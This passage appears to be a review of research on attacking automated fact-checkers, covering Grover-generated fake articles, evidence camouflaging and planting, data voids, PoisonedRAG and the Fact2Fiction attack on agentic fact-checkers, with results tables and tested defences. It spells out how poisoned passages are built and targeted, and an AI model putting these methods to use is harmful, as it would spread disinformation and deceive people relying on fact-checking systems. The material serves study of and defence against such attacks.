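Leite and colleagues suggest richer evidence, pointing out that obfuscation got 38% of false claims accepted on FEVER but only 15% on FEVEROUS, which supplies more than twice as many pieces of evidence per claim. However, FEVEROUS claims are also about three times as long, so a vague rewrite may just leave the verifier more details to check.

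None of this work tests an adaptive attacker. Someone who knew about the simplifier could run every draft through a similar one and submit only the wordings that still escaped a correct verdict.

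## Fabricated and altered documents in the evidence store

An attacker can also leave the claim unchanged and alter the documents the fact-checker reads. Before 2022, researchers who attacked fact-checkers mostly assumed those documents were accurate, although there was some reason to doubt Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's evidence. Du, Bosselut and Manning, in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, mention the Croatian Wikipedia, where nationalist bias affected articles for at least ten years, and employees of a medical device company who edited articles to favour treatments that used its product. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, cite an editor who changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

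People made those edits by hand. The two studies examined what would happen if language models did similar work for thousands of claims. They attacked trained classifiers using text generators from around 2019, so their success rates are out of date. Later attacks still build on the same two ideas, adding false documents and altering true ones.

### Ten false articles for each claim

Du and colleagues used Grover, a language model trained on news to write an article matching a given headline and website name. They gave it each FEVER claim as the headline and Wikipedia as the website, had it write ten articles for each claim, and split these into paragraphs to match the short documents in FEVER's store. This added 995,829 documents to a store of 5.4 million, so 15.5% of the whole store was poisoned. One false claim states that the wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988, which was actually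 its sixth year. From this claim, Grover produced an article about a monthly event in Boston that ran from 1988 to 2003.

The three target systems, CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA, had ranked high on the FEVER leaderboard. Each selects five sentences from the retrieved pages and passes them to a trained classifier. Du and colleagues tested only claims whose correct verdict was "refuted" or "not enough information", so the aim of the attack was always to change the verdict to "supported". The table gives accuracy, first for all these claims and then for each label before and after the full attack.

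| System | No attack | One poisoned sentence | Full attack | Refuted claims | "Not enough information" claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorefBERT | 73.05% | 34.80% | 28.59% | 74.0% → 39.6% | 72.1% → 17.5% |
| KGAT | 70.76% | 34.08% | 29.02% | 72.5% → 42.5% | 69.0% → 15.6% |
| MLA | 75.92% | 60.93% | 51.86% | 78.7% → 71.8% | 73.1% → 31.9% |

A single poisoned sentence among the five lowered CorefBERT's score by 38 points, and removing the limit on poisoned sentences lowered it by only six more. Giving KGAT's verifier ten sentences instead of five, still with one poisoned, did not reduce the harm. Its loss on refuted claims stayed at about 24 points, and its loss on the other claims rose slightly, from 49 to 51.

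MLA did much better on refuted claims. To find out why, Du and colleagues swapped components between systems. KGAT's retriever returned more poisoned sentences than MLA's (62.5% against 50.1%), and MLA's verifier got 72% of refuted claims right with its own retriever but only 23% with KGAT's. MLA's retriever probably explains most of its advantage. Some of the drop may also come from the mismatch, since a verifier adapts during training to the kind of sentences its own retriever returns.

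The attack also worked on scientific claims. Du and colleagues used Grover to generate 21,963 documents in the style of a medical news site and added them to SciFact's evidence store, making four in five documents there fake. The score for finding the right abstracts and labelling them correctly fell from 51.0 to 25.6 for VeriSci, the system built by Wadden and colleagues, from 58.0 to 37.5 for SciKGAT, and from 55.5 to 41.3 for ParagraphJoint.

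Some of the text that caused these losses was gibberish. One article about sugar taxes in India gave a survey figure of "-9 145 trillion". VeriSci's retriever only counts shared words, so nonsense on the right subject could rank as high as a real abstract.

Accuracy fell less on COVID-Fact, a set of claims from a Reddit forum about the pandemic, for which the system gets its evidence from Google. It dropped from 83.8% to 69.4% on 271 refuted claims, even though fake documents outnumbered genuine search results by almost three to one.

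### Why the false articles worked

False sentences can harm a verifier by misleading it or by displacing useful sentences from the five it receives as evidence. To separate the two effects, Du and colleagues replaced the poisoned sentences with random ones from Wikipedia. KGAT then lost under seven points on refuted claims, down from 30, and under eight on the remaining claims, down from 53. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the false sentences.

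Du and colleagues also replaced Grover's articles with 74 million news documents from the ordinary web that contained keywords from the claims. CorefBERT lost 2.6 points and KGAT 3.7, compared with losses of more than 40 points from fewer than a million Grover documents. Almost every claim (99%) matched at least one web document, but the retriever rarely selected sentences from these documents. The reported rate at the sentence stage was 17% for the web documents and 65% for Grover's.

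This result mostly shows the value of targeting a particular claim, although Du and colleagues present it as a comparison of synthetic with human-written content. Hardly anyone on the web argues that Starrcade began in 1988, so the news documents contained little evidence for or against the claim. A person who wrote ten false articles about Starrcade might well do as much damage as Grover. But no one would do this for thousands of trivial claims, whereas a language model can do it cheaply.

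Readers also had trouble spotting the fakes. For 1,000 claims, Du and colleagues showed three online workers the five retrieved sentences and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers identified 23.6% of the machine-written sentences, and 48.6% of the sentences they flagged were machine-written. The test is narrow because the workers judged who wrote each sentence, not whether it was true, and they saw it without the page it came from, which a journalist would check.

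The experiment made the attack easier because the attacker did not have to get a page indexed and found. FEVER systems find pages by looking up the names in a claim through Wikipedia's own search, but Grover's articles were not on Wikipedia. Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the search would return a false article whenever the article's keywords led to the same Wikipedia pages as the claim's.

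The attacker also knew the exact wording of the claim. In about 20% of cases Grover copied the claim into the article, and the systems got those cases wrong more often. Copying cannot explain CorefBERT's whole loss, because even if it had got every copied claim wrong, its accuracy on the other 80% would have been about 36%, still only half its accuracy without an attack. On the same assumption, MLA's accuracy would have been about 65%, so copying could explain more of its apparent loss.

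### False sentences inside genuine articles

Du and colleagues' other attack inserts sentences into existing articles. PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model, rewrites the false claim, and the attacker appends the result to articles on the same subject. For example, "Damon Albarn's debut album was released in 2011" becomes "His debut album was released in 2011", which would look natural in an article about Albarn. The attack removes nothing from the article, so the retriever can still find any sentence that refutes the claim.

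Editing articles lowered the fact-checkers' accuracy nearly as much as adding fabricated ones. CorefBERT's accuracy fell to 32.6%, KGAT's to 37.2% and MLA's to 52.7%. Editing several articles per claim worked best, but a single edit often caused a large drop. When Du and colleagues inserted the claim word for word, CorefBERT got fewer than 5% of claims right.

Another experiment used a program to swap the names and numbers in a claim for similar ones. For a claim about Albarn, it produced a sentence saying that "Stefan Blur" released a debut album in 1822, which no reader would take as evidence about Albarn. Even so, these sentences reduced KGAT's accuracy on claims without enough evidence from 69.0% to 16.7%, lower than with the paraphrases, while its accuracy on refuted claims barely changed (72.5% to 68.9%). KGAT seems to have stopped predicting "not enough information" whenever a sentence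 resembled the claim, regardless of whom the sentence was about. This weakness is cruder than being misled by false content, and it probably explains part of the accuracy loss in the main experiments too.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

Abdelnabi and Fritz classify possible attacks on evidence by the attacker's aim, the changes the attacker can make to the evidence store, the models the attacker needs, and how much the attacker knows about the target system. Their taxonomy groups the aims into two categories. *Camouflaging* hides the evidence that would settle a claim, so that the verdict becomes "not enough information". *Planting* introduces misleading evidence, so that the fact-checker reaches the verdict the attacker wants.

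They tested both on FEVER, mainly against KGAT, changing or adding at most five sentences per claim. Three of their methods show the range of what a small language model could already do.

*Omitting paraphrase* hides evidence without stating anything false. The attacker uses a retriever to find the sentences most relevant to the claim, and a paraphrasing model writes 20 versions of each. The attacker keeps the version that the retriever scores lowest against the claim, which tends to leave out the crucial detail. For example, one false claim is that the music producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. Wikipedia's sentence gives his real name, Shane Lee Lindstrom. The chosen paraphrase describes him only as a hip hop producer from Fort Erie, Ontario, which is true but does not help to check the claim. The method fails when all 20 versions keep the detail.

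*Claim-aligned rewriting* turns a sentence that contradicts a false claim into one that agrees with it. The attacker blanks out the words that matter most to the verdict, and a language model fills the gaps to fit the claim. For the claim that Telemundo broadcasts in English, the attack changed "Spanish" to "English" in a sentence about the network's owners and left most of the rest unchanged. Abdelnabi and Fritz had no fabricated examples to train the model on, so they gave it true claims with their supporting sentences, blanked out words in those sentences, and trained it to restore them. The model learned to fill the blanks to fit the claim, and it did the same when the claim was false. In the stronger version of the attack, the model writes 60 candidates and the attacker's own verifier picks the one that supports the claim most clearly.

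*Supporting generation* writes new sentences, which gives the attacker more freedom when there is no relevant sentence to rewrite. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained GPT-2 on true claims followed by supporting evidence, then gave it false or unverifiable claims. The attacker's verifier chose the two most supportive of 160 attempts. The model sometimes failed on claims containing a negative. When prompted to support the claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, it wrote that she had become a teacher and writer.

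The table shows KGAT's accuracy for claims with each correct verdict. A dash means Abdelnabi and Fritz did not report the attack for that verdict. For both planting methods, the table uses the version that selects among many candidates. The last row repeats Du and colleagues' result for comparison.

| Attack | Change to the store | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
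| None | none | 89.0% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Look-alike characters | replaces sentences | 39.6% | 50.3% | – |
| Omitting paraphrase | replaces sentences | 51.0% | 54.3% | – |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | adds sentences | – | 38.4% | – |
| Supporting generation | adds sentences | – | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Grover articles | adds articles | – | 42.4% | 15.5% |

The look-alike character attack replaces some letters with others that look the same but have different character codes. An attacker can use it to hide a sentence from a program while people can still read it.

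Accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%. This is the most important result because the sentences that refuted those claims were still in the store. Fewer than 2% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", so nearly all became "supported", and the attack success rate was roughly 45%. The attacker added only two sentences per claim, whereas Du and colleagues added ten articles. With one added sentence, accuracy on refuted claims still fell to 44%.

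Abdelnabi and Fritz also relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the claim's exact wording. After building the attacks, they had a model rephrase the claims and kept the roughly 70% that passed their checks, one of which was that KGAT's verdict without an attack stayed the same. Accuracy under claim-aligned rewriting was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with the new wording, and results for the other planting attacks were similar. Planted sentences therefore still work when the claim is reworded. The attacker must still know in advance what people will claim, but this is no obstacle for someone who is spreading the claim.

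The attacker also didn't need much inside knowledge. None of the attacks used the target's own verifier, and training the attacker's models on a tenth of FEVER changed most results by less than four points. Supporting generation improved with less data, because GPT-2 then wrote simpler sentences that agreed with the claim more directly.

### Why hiding evidence takes more access

Camouflaging evidence requires the ability to replace sentences in the store, while planting it only requires the ability to add them. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran some of the attacks twice, once replacing the original sentences and once adding the altered versions next to them. The omitting-paraphrase attack reduced KGAT's accuracy on supported claims from 89.0% to 51.0% when the altered sentences replaced the originals, but only to 88.8% when they were added.

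This is because a camouflaged sentence works by matching the claim badly. If the original sentence is still in the store, the retriever returns it and ranks the weakened copy lower. A planted sentence, by contrast, is written to match the claim closely. The retriever returned about 94% of the rewritten sentences, and the verifier then processed them alongside the genuine evidence. In the basic version of claim-aligned rewriting, removing the original evidence made little difference. Accuracy on refuted claims was 49.2% when the rewritten sentences replaced the original evidence and 51.2% when they were added to it.

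In practice this makes planting the more serious threat. Camouflaging requires editing rights to every source that holds the relevant fact, and an attacker might have these for a Wikipedia page but not for a newspaper or government site. Planting requires only somewhere to publish. For the same reason, Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend that fact-checkers draw on several independent sources. That should work well against camouflaging, since one intact copy of the fact can be enough, but less well against planting, which succeeds even when the fact-checker has the intact copy.

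Camouflaging is also harder to count as a successful attack, because "not enough information" may be the correct verdict on the remaining evidence. It can still help an attacker who wants to keep a true report from being confirmed, and it is hard to detect because every sentence the fact-checker reads may be accurate.

Abdelnabi and Fritz stress that although their attacks needed to replace genuine evidence, other attacks might not. An attacker could in principle bury genuine evidence by adding documents that rank above it. Wei and colleagues describe later attacks that work roughly this way, adding "jamming" documents to make correct evidence harder for the system to reach or use.

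### Data voids

In both studies, accuracy fell further on claims without enough evidence than on refuted ones. Grover's articles cut CorefBERT's accuracy by 34 points on refuted claims and by 55 points on claims without enough evidence. The obvious explanation is that when Wikipedia doesn't address a claim, the poisoned sentences have no genuine evidence to outweigh. If Wikipedia contradicts the claim, at least one of the verifier's five sentences may include that contradiction.

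Du and colleagues connect this to the *data void*, a subject with little reliable material to compete with planted text. The term comes from *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), a report on search engines. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, which has roughly 500 inhabitants. A search for the name returned mostly pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. With a little search optimisation, a new website about the place could probably have reached the first page of results. Most users would have looked no further, since fewer than 3% of searches on Bing led anyone to the second page. A verifier that reads only the top five passages would likewise miss anything ranked lower.

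A data void can also open suddenly when news breaks. Few people had searched for the Texan town of Sutherland Springs before November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church there. Within hours, when there was still little reliable reporting, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa. *Newsweek* then ran a headline that attributed the allegation to far-right media, but search results cut the headline short, so it seemed to state the allegation as fact. An automated fact-checker that searched the web that evening would have found plenty of text linking the attack to Antifa and almost nothing contradicting the link.

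Data voids arise in five ways, according to a classification by Golebiewski and boyd that *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adapts for chatbots. One is breaking news. A manipulator can also coin a new term, take over an old term that reliable writers no longer use, promote an unusual name for a familiar thing so that searches miss the usual sources, or encourage loaded questions that no serious source has answered.

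A void can be much narrower than a whole subject. FEVER labels the claim that the actress Tilda Swinton is a vegan "not enough information", because her Wikipedia article does not settle it. If someone added an invented sentence about this to the evidence store, it would be the only evidence on the point. There must be many such voids even for famous people and large companies, which have millions of pages written about them.

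Competition explains only part of the difference. Du and colleagues also ran a version of the attack in which Grover's articles were the only evidence available, so refuted claims had no genuine evidence either. If competition explained the whole difference, the gap between the two kinds of claim should have closed. It fell from 40 points to one for MLA, but only from 22 to 12 for CorefBERT and from 27 to 16 for KGAT. Du and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models had learned enough about the world in training to resist some false claims, though Grover may also have written weaker articles for those claims. KGAT's odd output for "Stefan Blur" gives another reason why the "not enough information" verdict was so fragile.

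If the store contains a fluent article that supports a claim and nothing that contradicts it, "supported" is a reasonable verdict. The mistake was to trust the article, and a verifier that sees only the text, not its source or age, has little chance of avoiding it. Better reading comprehension would not have solved the problem. Refuted claims are different, because the verifier had evidence against the claim and still gave the wrong verdict.

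More recent language models show the same pattern. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five false passages per claim to FEVER's store and had GPT-4o judge each claim from ten retrieved passages. GPT-4o had already judged each claim twice before the attack, once from memory and once with genuine evidence. The attack succeeded against 52% of the claims it had judged correctly both times, 75% of those it had judged "supported" one time and "refuted" the other, and 98% of those for which it had answered "not enough information" both times. A modern verifier's own knowledge therefore helps, but the verifier has almost no protection when both its knowledge and the evidence are insufficient.

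### True claims were harder to discredit

Both early studies had trouble turning "supported" verdicts into "refuted" ones. This requires evidence against a true claim, but Grover and GPT-2 only wrote evidence supporting the claim they were given, so someone first had to write an opposite claim. Du and colleagues used a program for this, but it worked poorly and once changed "Harry Potter" to "Harry bee". When they added the resulting articles, KGAT's accuracy on supported claims rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.5%.

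Writing the opposite claims by hand did not help the attack. Accuracy on 100 true claims went from 92% to 93%. Grover often generated text that agreed with the original claim, perhaps because its training data covered the same people and events. For example, when the opposite of "Bessie Smith was a singer" was given as a claim that she was a vegetarian, Grover wrote about a vegetarian who sang in a choir.

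Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote opposites for 150 true claims and had somewhat more success, because accuracy fell as they added more sentences. One of their failed attacks targeted the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. They planted three sentences that credited Columbia Pictures, and the retriever returned all three with the genuine one. KGAT still labelled the claim "supported", and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

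Abdelnabi and Fritz doubt that this reflects good judgement. They suspect that the verifier looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives little weight to those that disagree. That would explain why verifiers stayed with true claims as long as the genuine sentence was present, and accepted false claims as soon as one planted sentence agreed with them. The cause may be FEVER's training examples, which did not prepare the verifiers for conflicting evidence.

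A further test supports this suspicion. When Abdelnabi and Fritz removed the genuine evidence for the 150 claims, KGAT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 42.0%. When they then added the sentences against the claims, it rose to 52.6%. Many of the wrong verdicts shifted from "not enough information" to "refuted", as intended, but overall the evidence against the true claims made KGAT more likely to support them. Some of the planted sentences had accidentally confirmed the claim. Others clearly contradicted it, and KGAT seems to have sometimes counted a sentence as support because it was on the same subject.

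The *Soul Food* sentences also suggest a defence. All three name Columbia Pictures, but they date the release to 2012, 2009 and 2004. A language model that invents evidence has to invent the surrounding details too, and details it invents separately tend not to match. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose that a fact-checker should extract such details, check them as separate claims, and distrust evidence whose details fail, but they did not test the idea. An attacker who expects this defence could write all the false documents from one consistent story.

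### What later work changed

Better text generators have removed the asymmetry between true and false claims. With five planted passages among the ten retrieved, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded against 75% of claims on average, across 11 language models and four datasets. Half of the target claims were true, so even if every false claim flipped, at least half of the true ones must have flipped too. GPT-4o was given the likely counter-evidence when it wrote the passages, so it could explain that evidence away. The passages generated with Grover did not do this.

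In the same experiments, the proportion of poisoned documents in the whole store seems to matter little. Du and colleagues added almost a million documents to FEVER's store. Wu and colleagues added only one short passage per claim to the same 5.4 million documents, and these passages changed the verdict of Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024, on 58% of claims. The genuine evidence stayed in place, and the attacker could not see any part of the system. The attack's success depends on whether the passage reaches the verifier and what other evidence the verifier receives.

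The PoisonedRAG attack extended document planting to systems that answer any kind of question from retrieved documents. Altering genuine documents has proved at least as dangerous as inventing new ones. *GPE* tested language models from 2026 and found that real documents with a few key facts changed were, on average, the most damaging kind of poisoned document.

Guerra and colleagues published their false text on the live web instead of placing it directly in a store, with one page for each of 56 artificial data voids. The planted content appeared in 31% of the answers from three chatbots. It never appeared when the page was on a new website that nobody had submitted to a search engine, so getting a page found is an obstacle for attackers.

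## Poisoning fact-checkers that split claims into questions

A planted passage can do harm only if the retriever returns it. In the early attacks on evidence, the attacker could count on this because the fact-checker searched for the claim itself or for the names in it. An agentic fact-checker searches for answers to narrower questions, which the attacker doesn't see. This gives some protection against a general-purpose attack, but much less against an attacker who guesses the questions.

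### One part to be found, one part to mislead

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presents the attack that later studies use for comparison. It targets systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and plants passages that lead the system to give that answer.

Each passage must both rank among the retriever's top results and lead the language model to give the false answer. A copy of the question would match the search perfectly but contain no answer, while a convincing false report might share too few words with the question to rank high.

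Zou and colleagues therefore write two parts separately, then join them. For the misleading part, a language model writes about 30 words that imply the false answer. The attacker shows this text alone to a model, and asks for a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. On average this took fewer than three attempts. For the retrieval part, the attacker puts the question at the front, since no text resembles the question more closely than the question itself. An attacker who can inspect the retriever can also adjust this first part word by word, but that made little difference.

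With five such passages per question in a store of 2.7 million documents, the system gave the false answer to 97% of questions from the dataset Natural Questions. Planting the question alone worked only 3% of the time. Planting the misleading text alone worked 69% of the time, because the retriever returned only about half of those texts. (On another dataset, HotpotQA, the misleading text needed no help.)

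The 97% comes from a setting that favours the attacker. The system read five passages and the attacker planted five, so the model usually saw no genuine evidence. Wu and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to fact-checking and had GPT-4o read ten passages per claim. Five planted passages succeeded against 43% to 75% of claims, depending on the dataset, and a single one succeeded against 19% to 37%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones.

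PoisonedRAG's passages contain false statements but no instructions to the model. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull argues that defences built to detect hidden commands are useless against such attacks. Planting commands seems to work less well than planting false statements. When He and colleagues planted texts containing commands to give a particular verdict, the attack success rate against two agentic fact-checkers stayed between 13% and 22%.

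### Why splitting the claim helps

Those two fact-checkers were DEFAME and InFact. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model plans and runs searches, adds a summary of the useful results to a report, reasons about the claim using that report and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system plans new searches, for up to three rounds in all. *InFact* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) describes a version adapted for a competition, which writes all its questions at the start instead of planning in rounds. Because the same team built both systems, they are not really two independent tests of an attack.

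The designers split claims to make verdicts more accurate, and resistance to planted evidence is a side effect. For the claim about Sean Connery's supposed letter to Apple, a PoisonedRAG passage repeats the claim and adds, for example, that friends of Connery have confirmed it. The passage ranks high in a search for the claim. But an agentic fact-checker also generates a question about what kind of source first published the letter, and the planted passage doesn't answer it. The retriever is more likely to return the article about Scoopertino, and one such accurate answer can be enough to expose the letter as satire.

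He and colleagues found that, at a poison rate of 8% of the documents held for each claim, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 57.4% on a simple system that searches once for the claim, 42.4% on DEFAME and 45.3% on InFact. Planted passages made up 63% of what InFact retrieved, against 88% for the simple system. On DEFAME the share was still 84%, so most of the protection there must have come from the planted passages being irrelevant.

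Zou and colleagues had already seen a similar drop on an agent built with ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 72%, from 99% to 58% and from 91% to 52% on their three datasets.

Splitting claims into questions doesn't protect every agent. Wu and colleagues attacked a ReAct agent that checks claims, and succeeded against 88% to 94% of claims with five planted passages for each. On three of the four datasets, the agent did worse than a fact-checker that searched only once. Splitting can't help much when a claim has only one part, and many of these claims state a single fact, such as "Betsy Hodges became the mayor of Minneapolis in 2014". The agent's queries therefore probably stayed close to the claim. The retriever returned at least 98% of the planted passages.

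### How Fact2Fiction guesses the questions

In August 2025, He and colleagues released an attack called Fact2Fiction. The attacker first submits the claim to the fact-checker and saves the verdict and justification. A language model then plans the attack in four steps.

To guess the fact-checker's questions, the attack first takes the role of a fact-checker and writes up to ten questions that someone checking the claim would want answered.

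Next it plans a false answer to each question, writing the answers together so that they tell one consistent story and using the justification to decide what to contradict. For example, the fact-checker had refuted the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening because the bill put minor limits on community gardening but left people free to grow food for themselves and to trade it. An attacker who has seen this reasoning can contradict it directly by inventing registration rules so strict that people could hardly grow food for their own use or for trade, whereas one who hadn't seen it might just assert that the bill restricts gardening.

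The third step divides the budget, meaning the number of passages the attacker can plant. The model gives each question a weight from 0 to 10 according to its importance in the justification. If *m* is the total number of passages and *w*ₖ is the weight of question *k*, that question receives

$$m_k = m\cdot\frac{w_k}{\sum_{s} w_s}$$

passages, rounded to a whole number. Suppose the attacker can plant eight passages and there are four questions with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The weights add up to 8, so the most important question gets four passages, the next gets two and the others get one each. An even split would give every question two. Since the retriever returns five passages per search, four planted passages on the decisive question can outnumber the genuine ones, whereas two can't.

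Finally, the model predicts up to five search queries for each question. A second agent writes the passages, each no more than 30 words long, and puts one of the predicted queries at the front of each. This is PoisonedRAG's method of getting a passage retrieved, applied to each question instead of the whole claim.

### Results on DEFAME and InFact

The test used the AVeriTeC claims that each system had judged correctly beforehand, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. A poison rate of 1% means about eight planted passages per claim, and a rate of 8% means about 66. Both the attack and the fact-checkers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024.

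| System | Attack | Success at 1% | Success at 8% | Poisoned share of retrieved passages at 1% | Poisoned share of retrieved passages at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 57.4% | 69.1% | 88.1% |
| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 65.7% | 68.1% | 97.5% |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 65.6% | 83.9% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% | 95.1% |
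| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 63.2% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 59.9% | 25.4% | 82.7% |

Splitting the claim into questions gave almost no protection against Fact2Fiction at the 8% poisoning rate. The attack's success rate was 65.7% on the simple system and only slightly lower on DEFAME and InFact, which had system failure rates of 74.7% and 77.0%.

Fact2Fiction also needed far fewer poisoned passages. PoisonedRAG had to poison 16% of a claim's documents to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with about 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact. The InFact result at 1% is perhaps the most worrying in the table, because the attack reversed 46% of the system's verdicts even though three-quarters of the retrieved passages were genuine.

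Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with the attack. He and colleagues report no control run without poison, but the reversal rate of their weakest attack is a rough upper limit on random variation. That attack planted only the bare claim, or a statement that the claim was false, and reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's at the 1% rate. The paper also gives two different success rates for PoisonedRAG on DEFAME at 1% with the same models, 33.5% and 25.2%. Fact2Fiction leads in either case, and the lead is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

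DEFAME was also somewhat less accurate here than its published results suggest. Braun and colleagues report 68.8% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini on the same 500 claims. The version used by He and colleagues got 269 of the supported and refuted claims right, so it would have reached only 68.4% even if it had got the other 73 claims right.

The study doesn't report results separately for true and false claims. AVeriTeC's development set has 305 refuted claims and 122 supported ones, so most of the successful attacks probably made the system accept false claims. It is unclear whether Fact2Fiction can discredit true claims equally well.

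### Which parts of the attack matter

He and colleagues removed one planning step at a time. Without answer planning, the attacker still answers the questions but doesn't use the justification. Without budget planning, every question gets the same number of passages. Without query planning, each passage begins with the claim, as in PoisonedRAG. The table shows attack success rates.

| Version | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% |
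| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attack | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| No answer planning | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| No budget planning | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
| No query planning | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |

The attacker gains most from concentrating passages when they are scarce. At 1%, the version without budget planning did about as well as PoisonedRAG, so guessing the questions gave no clear advantage unless the attacker also decided which ones mattered. This makes sense because the attacker has about eight passages for up to ten questions, and an even split leaves one or none for the question that decides the verdict. With 66 passages, the attacker has enough for every question, and the benefit of planning shrinks to three or four points.

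Query planning showed the opposite pattern, adding about three points at 1% but 12 to 14 points at 8%. Passages that all begin with the claim compete for places in the same few searches, so adding more soon stops helping. Beginning them with different queries means they can fill the results of many searches.

The same results help explain why two attacks can get equally many passages retrieved and still differ in success. On InFact at 1%, planted text made up about 25% of the retrieved passages under both PoisonedRAG and Fact2Fiction, but Fact2Fiction's success rate was ten percentage points higher. The 25% figure is an average over all searches and counts every planted passage equally. It therefore doesn't reflect whether the passages were concentrated on the decisive question or scattered over minor ones, or whether they answered the question or merely repeated the claim, though both affect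 the verdict.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with fact-checkers that search only once, so dividing the budget can't fully explain it. Their ADMIT attack and the PoisonedRAG attack both got nearly all of their passages into the ten that GPT-4o read, but on FEVER, ADMIT succeeded against 63% of claims and PoisonedRAG against 49%. ADMIT's passages take account of the genuine evidence. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, drafts that flatly denied Amsterdam's status failed. The successful draft described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but The Hague as the capital in practice, so the verifier could accept the genuine evidence and still reach the wrong verdict.

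### Three defences

He and colleagues tested Fact2Fiction against three existing defences, all at the 1% poison rate.

The first defence was to check a paraphrase of the claim instead of the wording the attacker had prepared for. Fact2Fiction's success rate fell from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. This small effect is unsurprising, since Fact2Fiction's passages match the questions and not the claim's exact wording. Paraphrasing had no measurable effect on PoisonedRAG, although that attack relies on the original wording; an agentic fact-checker rewords the claim in its own searches anyway.

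The second defence sorted each set of retrieved passages into two clusters and discarded the tighter one, on the assumption that planted passages resemble each other.

| System | Attack | Success, no filter | Success, with filter | Failure rate, no filter | Failure rate, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 26.0% | 55.8% | 47.2% |
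| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 13.9% | 53.6% | 29.6% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 26.6% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

He et al. conclude that current defences are ineffective against Fact2Fiction. That seems to understate the effect of the filter, which stopped about two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The filter worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose passages are more alike because they all address the same claim.

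With the filter in place, DEFAME still gave a wrong verdict on 35.3% of claims under PoisonedRAG, although only 10.0% were the verdict the attacker wanted. Presumably the filter also discards genuine passages, which often resemble each other because they report the same facts. The study does not report a test of the filter on unpoisoned evidence, which would show whether this happens. The attacker also knew nothing about the filter, and an attacker who knew about it could vary the passages more.

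The third defence flags unnatural text by measuring how predictable each passage is to a language model. Fact2Fiction's passages read like ordinary prose, and their scores overlapped too heavily with those of genuine passages for the measure to separate them.

### What the justification gives away

He and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security. By their account, justifications improve the attack by up to 12.4 points when the budget is small. If that were right, there would be some reason not to disclose a fact-checker's reasoning.

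The 12.4 points are the difference between the full attack and the version without budget planning, on InFact at the 1% rate. But that version divides the passages evenly among the questions, which even an attacker who couldn't see the justification would have little reason to do. Such an attacker could guess that whether the Food Bill bans gardening matters more than how the public reacted to it. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of having priorities at all with the benefit of taking them from the justification. A fairer test would compare the full attack with a version in which the attacker's model sets the weights from the claim alone. The effect is also unstable, dropping to 1.9 points on the same system at the 2% rate.

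Answer planning gives a cleaner estimate of what the justification adds, because the attack still answers every question without answer planning. At 1%, answer planning added 1.5 points on DEFAME (four claims) and 2.6 on InFact (seven claims). At 8%, it added 3.7 and 6.6 points. These gains are real but modest. No version of the attack removed the justification entirely, so its combined effect is unknown.

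An attacker can also find the relevant evidence without consulting the fact-checker under attack. ADMIT searches the web for evidence against the attacker's intended verdict and gives that evidence, with a draft passage, to a fact-checker of its own. It then revises the draft until that fact-checker gives the wrong verdict or 50 attempts have failed. Five passages cost $0.40 to $0.70 per claim. With ten passages retrieved, ADMIT's success rate was on average 13.8 points higher than PoisonedRAG's. Fact2Fiction had about as large a lead on the agentic systems, though the two settings are too different for an exact comparison. One piece of evidence that ADMIT found came from Science Feedback, a site where people publish fact-checks, so attackers could still use reasoning published elsewhere if a platform kept its own justifications secret.

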